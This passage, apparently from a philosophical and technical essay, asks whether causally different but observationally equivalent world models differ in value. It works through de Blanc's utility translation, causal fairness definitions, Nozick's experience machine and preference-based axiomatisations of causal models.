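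Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, apply the same idea to whole world models. They want to build simulated worlds for testing AI systems before release. They point out that a simulation for a simple robot doesn't need to include the quantum physics of the whole planet. It only needs to give the right probabilities for what the robot will experience after any sequence of actions. They call these probabilities an *interface*. They recommend choosing, from all the world models with the same interface, one that needs little computation or is easy to interpret.

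A and B have different interfaces for an agent that can get residents to walk. But Rosas and colleagues also consider agents that only watch. Outcomes for these agents don't depend on any action, so the models reduce to hidden Markov models, which predict sequences that nobody influences, and A and B become interchangeable. The same rule therefore works like the predictive criterion for an agent that can only watch and like the action criterion for one that can act.

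A related method, from *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), uses this contrast within a single model to group the possible values of a cause in two ways. The *observational partition* puts two values together if $P(y \mid x)$ is the same for both, and the *causal partition* does so if $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the same. In model A, walking and not walking are in separate groups under both partitions. In model B, they are in separate observational groups because walkers sleep better, but in the same causal group because getting someone to walk doesn't change their sleep.

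The paper proves that in almost all cases the causal partition only merges observational groups and never splits them. There are exceptions, such as Bareinboim and colleagues' example of a treatment that affects recovery although the two are statistically independent. Grouping the values of a cause by what they predict therefore usually keeps every distinction that matters for action, plus some that don't. This doesn't help us choose between models A and B, because both give the same observational groups. To find the causal groups, we would need to know which model is true or run an experiment.

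### De Blanc's maps between models

De Blanc's method for ontological crises is meant for agents that act, and it translates utilities directly. Each world model has a finite set of states. For every action $a$, a matrix $T^a$ gives the probability of each next state from each current state. A matrix $S$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

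The method looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map $\psi$ that does the same in the other direction. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities $\phi$ assigns them for that new state.

Good maps allow each model to imitate the other. To imitate the new model, for instance, we translate its current state into the old model with $\phi$, apply the old model's matrix for the action, and translate the result back with $\psi$. De Blanc measures the remaining error with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

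$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero if $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution and grows as $q$ gives less probability to what is likely under $p$. For two matrices, $D$ is the sum over all starting states. The method chooses the maps that minimise

$$\sum_a \Big[ D(T_1^a \parallel \psi T_0^a \phi) + D(T_0^a \parallel \phi T_1^a \psi) \Big] + D(S_1 \parallel S_0 \phi) + D(S_0 \parallel S_1 \psi)$$

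(The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, which differs slightly from the printed formula.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. A search from random starting points produced a map that matches the ends with the ends and divides the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end.

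To apply the method to the walking example, let the states be the four combinations of walking and sleep, fully visible, and let each step bring a new, randomly chosen resident. The old model is A and the new one is B. If the only action is to wait and watch, both models predict the survey table at every step. The identity map, which matches each state with the state that has the same description, then has no error. The method therefore finds no difference between the models and carries the utility function over unchanged.

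Now add an action that sets $X=1$. From any state, model A predicts that the next resident will walk and sleep well with probability 0.9, and walk and sleep badly with probability 0.1. Model B gives both outcomes a probability of 0.5. Under the identity map, the errors for each starting state are

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.74$$

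bits, depending on which model imitates the other. Over four states, the total is about 5.1 bits. If we insist on the identity map anyway, the resident keeps the same utility function, and the 5.1 bits are only a sign that the models fit together badly. The difference between A and B then appears as a poor fit and not as a difference in value.

But the method doesn't insist on the identity map. It looks for the smallest total error, and here a different map does better. Applying de Blanc's formula to this example gives a best map that treats B's state "walks and sleeps badly" as 58% the same state in A and 42% A's state "walks and sleeps well". This makes B's prediction for the action look more like A's, at the price of some error in the sensor terms. The utility of walking and sleeping badly rises from −0.2 to about 0.22, which changes what a resident who believes B should do:

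| Expected utility in model B | Original utility | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the resident alone | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Get the resident to walk | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The problem gets worse if we add an action that sets $X=0$, because translating the utility then reverses which action is better. In model B, walking is worth 0.3 and not walking 0.5 under the original utility, but about 0.51 and 0.29 under the translated one. The resident has accepted that walking doesn't improve sleep, but would still walk, as if model A were true.

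This can't be the right translation. A resident who walks but sleeps badly is in the same condition whichever model is true, and the sensors show it plainly. The models disagree about how often getting people to walk leads to that condition, and the method has turned part of this disagreement into a change in the value assigned to the condition. The size of the distortion depends on how heavily the formula weights the sensors relative to the actions. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and meant to start a discussion, and did not test it on models that differ only in their causal arrows.

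A better method would separate the question of which states correspond from the question of what actions do. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, suggest a way to do this by specifying which changes to each part of a world model leave its meaning intact. For example, two models of a table with a red and a blue block might store the blocks in opposite order, which is harmless if everything else follows the same swap. The models' best plans are sure to correspond only if the states, the utilities and the predicted results of actions all match under the same alignment.

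Models A and B pass most of these checks. Their variables and utilities match, and their causal graphs are Markov equivalent, which is the standard Kori and Russo apply to graphs. They fail only on the results of actions, which Kori and Russo note that Markov equivalence need not preserve. The resident can therefore keep the old utility function but must work out a new plan.

### Forecasts from records of past actions

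Input-output processes, predictive state representations and de Blanc's matrices all distinguish A from B because they contain probabilities for what follows an action. An agent that estimates these probabilities from records of what people did may get them wrong. In a log of residents from model B, 90% of those who walk sleep well. A program that labelled walking as the action and sleep as the result would learn that walking leads to good sleep with probability 0.9, but the probability that someone sleeps well after being made to walk is 0.5.

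With those figures, de Blanc's matrix for getting residents to walk would be the same in B as in A. The identity map would again fit perfectly, so the method would merge the two models even though it has a separate matrix for the action. Labelling one column of the data "action" is therefore not enough to satisfy the action criterion.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how an agent can mislead itself in this way. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program watches many rounds without being able to see what the expert was told, and correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Then the program has to choose. If it picks box 1 and treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is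 in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2. The real chance of a prize is one half:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The solution is to treat the program's own choices as interventions, which provide no evidence about where the prize was. The program can still learn from what it finds in the box. If it could see where the prize was before choosing, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer, because the choice would add no information.

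Ortega and colleagues add that this calculation requires knowing the causal structure. Suppose that opening a box determined where the prize was. The program would have seen the same rounds, but its choice really would guarantee a prize. These two versions of the game are related in the same way as models B and A, but without the noise.

The problem is easy to overlook because of how actions are usually represented in control theory and reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trying things out. An action is usually a label that selects one distribution from a family, not a random variable with its own probability, so the formula has no way to treat the action as evidence. Input-output processes and predictive state representations are also defined this way. The definitions are sound, but an error arises when someone estimates the family of distributions from data in which people chose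 their actions for reasons connected with the outcome.

Barnett and Crutchfield's vocabulary can make this step easy to miss. They call a process with inputs "causal" if its outputs don't depend on future inputs, which is a condition on timing. They also suggest trying every way of dividing a recorded process into a possible input and output, then choosing between the candidates on grounds such as simplicity or prior knowledge. In the survey, the output matches the input 90% of the time whether we take walking or sleep as the input. The two candidates are equally simple, so only prior knowledge could decide between them.

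Kori and Russo list conditions under which a forecast from a log equals the effect of acting. One is *consistency*, meaning that people who chose to walk had the same result they would have had if someone had assigned them to walk. Another is positivity for the actions in each state. Finally, the actions must be random, or at least nothing outside the recorded state may influence both the action and its result. Without these conditions, they write, the forecast is "only a predictive conditional". The log from model B fails the last condition because how well people sleep influences whether they walk.

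*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that records of other agents' behaviour are generally not enough to predict what will happen when the learner acts. It also shows that models can make the same predictions about every intervention but different predictions about observations. In the walking example, model C and a model in which walking and sleep are two unrelated coin tosses make the same predictions however walking or sleep is set, but only C predicts a correlation when nobody interferes. The action criterion would merge them unless it counted leaving people alone as an action, as de Blanc's method does when waiting is on its list of actions.

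Some methods for learning predictive states assume that the problem doesn't arise in their data. *An Efficient, Expressive and Local Minima-free Method for Learning Controlled Dynamical Systems* (2017) assumes that whoever collected the data used a *blind policy*, choosing actions without looking at the observations. Conditioning on the action then gives the same result as intervening. For other data, the paper mentions weighting each case to correct for how likely the recorded action was.

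In a log of 100 residents from model B, 45 walk and sleep well, and 5 walk and sleep badly. Good sleepers walk with probability 0.9 and bad sleepers with probability 0.1. Dividing each group of walkers by its probability of walking gives $45/0.9 = 50$ and $5/0.1 = 50$, so the corrected chance of good sleep is 0.5, which is correct under model B. If model A is true, everyone walks with probability 0.5 before their sleep is determined. Dividing both groups by 0.5 gives 90 and 10, so the chance stays at 0.9. The log is the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the weights must already know whether sleep affects walking.

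## Do the two models differ in what is valued, or only in what to do?

The utility function $u = Y - 0.2X$ ranks outcomes the same way under models A and B. A resident who switches from A to B therefore still wants the same things and only needs a new plan for getting them.

Any extra worth walking has if A is true is *instrumental*, meaning that it comes entirely from what walking leads to. The resident dislikes the effort but accepts it for the sake of better sleep.

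Someone whose values all take this form can apply the predictive criterion to A and B without losing anything they value. They would lose guidance about what to do if they also used the two models interchangeably for planning, but the criterion doesn't require that. They can treat A and B as the same model when stating their goals and as different models when planning. The action criterion also permits this, because it doesn't require two models to differ in value. Choosing between the criteria requires a value that refers to the causal relation itself.

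### A carer who wants to be the reason

Suppose the survey covers patients in a care home, and $X=1$ now means that a carer takes the patient for regular walks. In model A the walks help patients sleep, and in model B patients who sleep well have the energy to go. The carer wants the patient to sleep well, and also wants the care to be the reason. We can write this as a utility on pairs of a model $M$ and an outcome:

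$$w(M, x, y) = y - 0.2x + 0.5\,c(M, x, y)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the patient walked, slept well, and, according to the equations of $M$, would have slept badly without the walks, and 0 otherwise. In model A, a patient who walks and sleeps well has $N=0$ and would have slept badly without the walks, so $c$ is 1. In model B, the walks don't affect anyone's sleep, so $c$ is always 0.

| Walks | Sleeps | $u$ in both models | $w$ in model A | $w$ in model B |
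|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Well | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Yes | Badly | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| No | Well | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Badly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility if nobody interferes | | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.4 |

The top row has the same $x$ and $y$ in both models but a different value of $w$. Even the ranking of outcomes changes, since a good night after a walk is the best outcome in A but only the second best in B. This matters to a carer who can't change anything, because the last row shows that they should hope A is true if they use $w$, but have no reason to hope for one model over the other if they use $u$.

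If the carer switches from A to B, merging the models does more harm than before. Applied to passive data, de Blanc's method would carry over the column for A, including the 1.3. In model B, taking a patient for walks would then seem to be worth $0.5 \times 1.3 + 0.5 \times (-0.2) = 0.55$, when the correct figure is 0.3. Not taking the patient for walks is worth 0.5, so the carer would keep up the walks to get something that, according to B, walks never provide. This is an inference from the method, since de Blanc did not discuss values of this kind.

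Perhaps $w$ is not a good thing to want. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Jacinta and Abdullah passing a pond where a child is drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who helps. The paper concludes that her preference isn't benevolent, since a benevolent person wants whatever is better for the child.

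The carer can go wrong in the same way. Suppose A is true and a pill would give 95% of patients a good night without any walking. The pill scores higher on $u$, at 0.95 against 0.7, but the walks score higher on $w$, at 1.15 against 0.95, although fewer patients would sleep well. The carer would even prefer a patient who needs the walks to one who always sleeps well without them, because the second case scores only 1 on $w$. Greaves and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a man hopes that a landslide is severe because he could then save six people, even though 14 would die. In a mild landslide he could save only two, but only one person would die.

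This is a strong objection to having such a value, at least when someone's welfare is at stake, but it doesn't show that the value is empty. We can criticise Jacinta for wanting to cause the rescue only if there is something she wants, and a defender of the predictive criterion needs to show that there isn't. Greaves and colleagues also don't say that every desire to make a difference is wrong. And a value about causes need not be about oneself. A teacher may want pupils to pass because they understood the material, and many people want a bank to refuse loans because of applicants' finances, not their race.

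### Two lenders with the same data

Research on fairness in machine learning contains a worked example in which the causes seem to matter but the data can't reveal them. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed a test called *equalised odds*, which a score passes if it is independent of group membership among people with the same actual outcome. For loans, this means that the spread of scores must be the same in every group among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro call such a test *oblivious* because it uses only the joint distribution of group, score and outcome. They then describe two scenarios that no oblivious test can tell apart.

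Let $G$ be an applicant's group, either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $L$ be 1 if the applicant would repay and −1 if not. In Scenario I, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 would repay. The lender also sees a financial record $R$, which equals $L$ plus random noise, so it depends on group only through repayment. The most accurate score is $G + R$, but adding $G$ looks like profiling, so the fair score seems to be $R$ alone.

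In Scenario II, group affects wealth $W$, and the chance of repaying depends on wealth alone:

$$P(L=1 \mid W) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2W}}$$

The most accurate score is now $W$, and using it does not seem directly discriminatory. But $W$ fails equalised odds. To satisfy it, the lender has to use $W - G$, which subtracts a point from everyone in group 1 and adds a point to everyone in group −1.

Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that $W$ in Scenario II behaves exactly like $G + R$ in Scenario I. It follows that $W - G$ behaves exactly like $R$. Three applicants show what this means:

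| Applicant | Group | $R$, or $W - G$ | $G + R$, or $W$ | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| Third | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

In Scenario I, the first and second applicants have equally good financial records, but a lender who uses the more accurate score rates the first one lower because of their group. In Scenario II, the first and third applicants are equally wealthy and equally likely to repay, but a lender who uses the corrected score treats them differently because of their groups. So the corrected score (third column) seems fair in Scenario I, and the more accurate score (fourth column) seems fair in Scenario II. A test computed from the joint distribution must give the same result for each score in both scenarios, so it can't match both judgements.

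The argument relies on those judgements. Someone who thinks fairness requires only equalised odds can say that the third column is fair in both scenarios, and that the correction in Scenario II makes up for an injustice in how wealth is distributed. But anyone who accepts both judgements has a value that the predictive criterion rules out. The disagreement isn't about results either, because with a given score and cut-off, the lender makes the same number of loans to each group and has the same number of defaults in both scenarios.

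Unlike the graphs of A and B, the graphs of the example's two scenarios are not Markov equivalent, so they can share a distribution only if faithfulness fails (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017, *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*). Such a failure would normally be an unlikely coincidence, but here someone designed the score and deliberately subtracted $G$ to make two influences cancel.

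*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives a hypothetical example that needs no such cancellation, in which a program decides which teachers to fire. It fires 5.8% of teachers given weak classes and 5.8% of those given strong ones, so it looks fair. But a school's neighbourhood affects both how strong its classes are and whom the program fires. Correcting for this shows that the program would fire 13% of teachers if all of them had weak classes and about 4.4% if all had strong ones.

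The correction depends on the direction of an arrow in the causal graph. Suppose instead that having a weak class tended to get teachers moved to poorer neighbourhoods. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so every figure in the data could stay the same. But a weak class would then make no overall difference to a teacher's chance of being fired, because its direct effect and its effect through the move would cancel out.

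### Fairness defined by causes

Kilbertus and colleagues respond to the lending example with definitions that refer to the causal graph. They call a variable *resolving* if group membership influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A score shows *unresolved discrimination* if a chain of arrows runs from group membership to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

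If we accept financial records and wealth as resolving, this definition matches both judgements about the lenders. In Scenario I, $R$ passes and $G + R$ fails because $G$ enters the score directly. In Scenario II, $W$ passes and $W - G$ fails for the same reason.

Their other definition concerns *proxies*, such as a name that reveals someone's race. A score $S$ shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy $P$ to a different value would leave its distribution unchanged:

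$$P(S \mid do(P = p)) = P(S \mid do(P = p'))$$

This is a value stated in terms of interventions, which is what the action criterion allows and the predictive criterion doesn't.

*Path-specific fairness* is more flexible, because it lets people decide which chains of arrows are acceptable. In the Berkeley admissions case, an applicant's sex could affect admission directly or through the choice of department, and someone might object only to the direct path. Counterfactual fairness, a related but stricter definition, requires that a person would have received the same treatment had they belonged to another group. Makhlouf and colleagues count nineteen causal definitions of fairness and rank them by Pearl's three levels.

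The law draws similar distinctions. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) connects direct effects to *disparate treatment*, the legal doctrine against using a protected attribute in a decision. It connects indirect effects to *disparate impact*, which concerns neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group and allows exceptions for business necessity.

### Objections to causal fairness

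Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to the consequences of these definitions. They consider colleges that value both graduation and diversity, whatever weight each college gives the two. They prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is worse by all these colleges' standards than some other feasible policy. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, each causal definition they tested led to fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could have had.

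In one version, the only permissible policy is a lottery. Suppose a college sees only race and test scores, race affects scores through schooling, and the rule forbids this influence. Suppose also that an applicant with any given score might have had any other score if their race had been different. The rule requires the applicant with the best chance of admission to have the same chance as the average over all the scores they might have had as a member of the other group. Since no one has a higher chance than this applicant, the average can equal theirs only if everyone in the other group has that same chance. The same argument applied in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group has it too, whatever their score.

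Nilforoshan and colleagues judge policies by a utility defined on outcomes, so their result can't settle whether the causal path matters in itself. Someone who thinks it does could accept fewer graduates for the sake of fairness. That position is harder to defend when the policy also admits fewer people from the group it was meant to protect. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for the ordinary, non-causal version of equalised odds, so the problem isn't specific to causal definitions.

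Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a more basic difficulty in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* A causal graph treats each arrow as a separate mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. To find the direct effect of sex on admission, we imagine everyone applying to the mathematics department, then imagine their sex switched. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that there is a "sex-on-its-own" that could keep its meaning through such changes. They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, much as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor, not a result of it.

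If they are right, some of the interventions in these definitions make no sense and the action criterion can't use them, but it can still use others. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) cites a study in which researchers changed the names on job applications to ones associated with another race, and employers responded differently to equally good applicants. The experiment changed what employers believed about an applicant's race without changing anyone's race.

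It is also hard in practice to find out which graph is right. *Causal Humility* (2026) notes that causal claims about fairness depend more heavily on a valid model than statistical ones do. Even in the Berkeley case, no earlier work had definitively answered whether the admissions were fair if unrecorded common causes are possible, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025). This makes it hard to know whether a policy is fair, but people can value fairness even when they can't check for it.

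### The experience machine

The idea that people care about what lies behind their observations is older than this debate. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. Someone could float in a tank for life while believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in, and concludes that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He argues that we want to do things, not just experience doing them, and to be a certain kind of person.

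In 1989 he added a case without a machine. A man is happy because he believes that his wife is faithful, his children love him and critics admire his work, but all of them are deceiving him and he never finds out. Few of us would want our own children to live such a life. Some philosophers still hold that only mental states matter to well-being, and deny that these cases refute their view.

The experience machine resembles models A and B only in that one person's evidence fits both possibilities. Someone standing next to the tank can see that the person inside has written no novel, so a utility on outcomes that includes whether the novel exists can distinguish the two lives without mentioning causes. Models A and B, however, agree about who really walks and who really sleeps well, not just about how things seem. At most, the experience machine shows that values can refer to more than a person's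 own experiences.

Nozick briefly mentions another device that comes closer, the *result machine*, which produces in the world any result that a person would have produced. The novel gets written and the patient sleeps well, but the machine brings this about instead of the person. Nozick finds this disturbing too, because such machines would live our lives for us. Under the utility function $w$, a carer would lose the extra 0.5 when the machine took over, even if every patient slept just as well.

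Even here, an observer who looked in the right place could see the machine. This suggests a defense of assigning utilities to outcomes. If a value seems to depend on a cause, perhaps the list of outcomes was incomplete.

### Can more variables replace causal values?

Let $J$ be a variable that equals 1 if walking affects sleep and 0 if it doesn't. The carer's utility function then becomes

$$w = Y - 0.2X + 0.5\,XYJ$$

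and depends only on the values of three variables. The same trick works for the lenders if we add a variable for how group membership affects the score. Formally, nothing prevents this.

But it doesn't save the predictive criterion. If people can observe $J$ without intervening, A and B no longer have the same observational distribution, since $J$ is always 1 in A and always 0 in B. The criterion then doesn't merge them. If they can't, they see the same things as before, and the carer values something that values can't refer to under the criterion.

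Replacing $J$ with something more ordinary, such as a hormone, need not distinguish the two models. Suppose that in model A walking raises the level of a hormone that brings sleep, while in model B sleep raises its level and the hormone gives people the energy to walk. These two chains are Markov equivalent, so they can still predict the same observations. Recording when the hormone rises, or measuring other variables, might help. But if the carer wants the walks to be the reason for the good sleep, the hormone level is only evidence of that.

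Decision theorists have met the same problem in another form. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) discuss a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either of them. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", no utility function allows this preference, because the value of the coin toss is an average of their values and can't be higher than both.

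The philosopher John Broome's solution is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "Bob gets the kidney in a fair lottery" differs from "Bob gets the kidney". Bradley and Stefánsson object that this adds a new kind of outcome without explaining how the outcome is related to the available actions, or what makes the lottery fair. They also object that, without limits on redescription, it makes decision theory trivial, because someone can excuse any inconsistent choice by adding a detail to the outcomes.

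Broome himself noted that the solution conflicts with an assumption in the statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory that people can rank every assignment of outcomes to states of the world. The carer, for example, would have to rank options in which walks make a patient sleep well in a world where walks have no effect on sleep.

The variable $J$ avoids the first of these problems because the causal model gives it a meaning. But then the rewritten utility function still relies on the causal structure it was supposed to make unnecessary.

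Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to let utility depend on what would have happened as well as on what did happen. They rank "Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" above "Bob gets the kidney, and would have got it either way". The function $w$ is similar, since it uses the model to calculate how the patient would have slept without the walks. In *Desirability of Conditionals* (2016), Stefánsson also argues that we can't reduce the value of such a counterfactual to the values of facts.

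This approach also has a drawback. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that preferences like these can't maximise expected utility as they define it, because their definition requires people to care only about what actually happens. They still treat the preferences as rational, and conclude that rationality doesn't require maximising expected utility.

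## How much of a causal model can be read off preferences over actions?

A resident who takes up walking may believe model A and want better sleep, or may believe model B and simply enjoy walking. We can't tell which from this one choice, because it depends on both beliefs and values, but we might be able to tell from several choices. Suppose the resident wants good sleep at least a little, and we ask what they would pay for the pill that guarantees it. If they believe A, the pill is worth much less to them once they walk, because it then raises the chance of good sleep from 0.9 to 1 instead of from 0.1 to 1. If they believe B, the pill raises the chance from 0.5 to 1 whether or not they walk.

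Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, work out when comparisons like these reveal a complete causal model. In their framework, a *primitive* action sets one or more variables to chosen values, or sets none. A *conditional* action depends on the result of a test, as in "if the resident sleeps badly, give them the pill, and otherwise do nothing". Tests can refer to background inputs, which actions can't change. The agent ranks all actions of both kinds.

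The theorem uses deterministic equations, so all chance comes from the background inputs. A *context* is a complete setting of those inputs. The context and the equations together determine what every action would lead to, so a context plays the same role as one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses.

To compare the three models in this framework, it helps to give them the same two inputs, the fair coin $U$ and the noise $N$:

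$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & X := U, \quad Y := X \oplus N \\
\text{B:}\quad & Y := U \oplus N, \quad X := Y \oplus N \\
\text{C:}\quad & X := U, \quad Y := U \oplus N
\end{aligned}
$$

Model B looks different from before, but $U \oplus N$ is also a fair coin that is independent of $N$, so none of its probabilities change. If nobody interferes, all three models now agree about walking and sleep in every single context, not just on average. They disagree only about interventions. Take the context $U=0, N=0$, which covers the 45% of residents who neither walk nor sleep well:

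| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get them to walk | Walks, sleeps well | Walks, sleeps badly | Walks, sleeps badly |
| Give them the pill | Doesn't walk, sleeps well | Walks, sleeps well | Doesn't walk, sleeps well |

Halpern and Piermont's central definition turns such facts into choices. In a given situation, setting $X=1$ results in $Y=1$, by the agent's lights, if the agent is indifferent to a further intervention that sets $Y=1$ as well:

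$$do(X=1) \;\sim\; do(X=1, Y=1)$$

Someone who believes A doesn't mind whether this resident also gets the pill, because walking has already done what the pill would do. Someone who believes B or C thinks the pill would help. Without the pill, they expect the resident to sleep badly anyway, so they don't mind whether somebody keeps the resident awake.

### Five axioms and a theorem

Halpern and Piermont require the agent's preferences to satisfy five axioms:

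- *Cancellation*: what the agent wants done in one situation doesn't depend on what it would do in another. If giving bad sleepers the pill is at least as good as doing nothing for them when good sleepers are left alone, it is also at least as good when good sleepers have to walk.
- *Model uniqueness*: in each context, the agent takes only one combination of values seriously, which means that it has no doubts about the equations.
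- *Definiteness*: after any intervention, each remaining variable has at least one value to which the agent would be indifferent to setting it.
- *Centeredness*: setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
- *Recursivity*: the effects that the agent's preferences reveal never run in a circle.

They prove that an agent's preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a causal model, a set of probabilities for the contexts and a utility function on outcomes under which the agent always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. An analyst with only a list of variables and the agent's ranking of actions can therefore construct equations, probabilities and utilities that explain the ranking.

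Model uniqueness is a demanding axiom, since many people are unsure how the world works. The theorem can still cover an agent who is unsure between A and C if we add a background input that determines which equation for sleep holds, and treat the agent's doubt as doubt about that input. This doesn't work for an agent who cares about walking and is unsure between A and B. Walking would affect sleep in some contexts and sleep would affect walking in others, but recursivity requires a single order of causes for all contexts. Such doubt is reasonable, so this is a limitation of the theorem.

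The theorem also covers only single decisions. Halpern and Piermont leave plans with several steps to later work.

### Differences that the agent doesn't care about

Suppose the agent cares only about sleep, so that $u = Y$. Models B and C disagree about whether the pill makes people walk. To find out which model the agent believes, we would compare how it values the pill alone, the pill plus walking, and the pill plus staying at home. All three are worth 1, so the agent is indifferent among them. Halpern and Piermont's definition then implies that the pill results in walking and also in not walking.

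An agent who cares only about sleep has the same preferences whether it believes B or C, because the two models predict the same sleep in every context after every action, however many tests the action contains. Its preferences would be different if it believed A, because getting someone to walk changes their sleep only in A.

*Strong definiteness* rules out this kind of ambiguity. It strengthens the third axiom by requiring that, in every situation the agent takes seriously, each remaining variable has exactly one value that the agent would be indifferent to setting it to. Halpern and Piermont prove that the causal model is unique, except in contexts the agent gives zero probability, if and only if strong definiteness holds.

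The original utility function, $u = Y - 0.2X$, satisfies it. The pill guarantees good sleep and leads 90% of residents to walk in B but only 50% in C, so its expected utility is

$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

respectively. For the residents who neither walk nor sleep well, someone who believes B would rather combine the pill with an instruction to stay at home, which raises the utility from 0.8 to 1. Someone who believes C sees no point in the instruction, because these residents would stay at home anyway. A slight dislike of walking is therefore enough to reveal an arrow that was invisible before.

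If we apply the action criterion by looking at one agent's preferences, we keep only the distinctions that agent cares about. This is an inference from the theorem, and it makes the test narrower than the criterion itself, which depends only on whether an intervention has different results. The narrower test seems right as a guide to what the agent values now. If someone cares only about sleep, their values don't depend on whether the pill makes people walk. But it would be rash to delete that difference from the agent's world model, because the agent might later hurt a knee and start to care about walking. Peirce's demand that a statement's meaning serve every purpose favours the wider test.

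The method can fail for people who value causes for their own sake, like the carer who wants the walks to be the reason a patient sleeps well. Suppose the carer believes A and considers a patient who neither walks nor sleeps well. Taking the patient for walks is worth 1.3, because the patient then sleeps well and the walks are the reason. Adding the pill lowers this to 0.8, because the patient would then have slept well without the walks. Keeping the patient awake lowers it to −0.2. Neither addition leaves the carer indifferent, so definiteness fails and the theorem can't assign this carer a causal model. Halpern and Piermont don't discuss such a case, but the failure follows from their choice to define utility on the values of variables. Preferences over actions still distinguish this carer from one who cares only about results, but the theorem can't represent the difference.

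### Bets on things that nobody values

Bets can get around the problem of indifference, because someone who doesn't care whether a neighbour walks will care once they have money on it. Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, uses bets this way in a theory built on Savage's. The decision maker first chooses a policy, which sets some variables and leaves the others to nature, and then chooses a bet on those others.

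In this theory, one variable causes another if setting the first changes which bets on the second the decision maker prefers when interventions hold every other variable fixed. For example, suppose a bet wins \$1 if a resident walks and loses \$1 otherwise. After the resident takes the pill, the bet is worth 80 cents on average to someone who believes B and nothing to someone who believes C. Preferences over this bet therefore distinguish the two models even if the bettor cares only about sleep and money.

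Three axioms connect these causes with the decision maker's beliefs. The first is that causes never form a circle. The second is that each cause carries some information about its effect that the effect's other causes don't. The third is that if neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once their causes are known. Schenone proves that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when an acyclic graph represents them, and that this graph is unique. Preferences can therefore distinguish even Markov equivalent graphs, because such graphs imply different bets after some intervention. A fourth axiom says that once the decision maker knows the values of all of a variable's causes, it makes no difference whether nature or an intervention set them. If preferences also satisfy this axiom, the decision maker's beliefs about interventions match those that Pearl's method would give.

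The theorem requires a complete list of variables, so model C has to include working hours. It also requires every combination of values to have nonzero probability, but in model C as it stands, walking and regular hours always go together. To meet this condition, the town would need a few people with regular hours who don't walk and a few with irregular hours who do.

The theorem also requires preferences over very many hypothetical bets, including bets on what would happen if somebody fixed nearly every variable at once. Those preferences would be hard to test in people. Schenone sets this problem aside because the "decision maker" in the theory is a researcher's statistical model, and the axioms concern how such a model should treat causes.

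Schenone uses bets, which reveal what a person believes about every variable, whether or not they value it. Halpern and Piermont have no separate bets, because their agent gets its utility directly from what the action brings about. Their method therefore finds only the causal beliefs that bear on what the agent already wants.

### From beliefs to the truth

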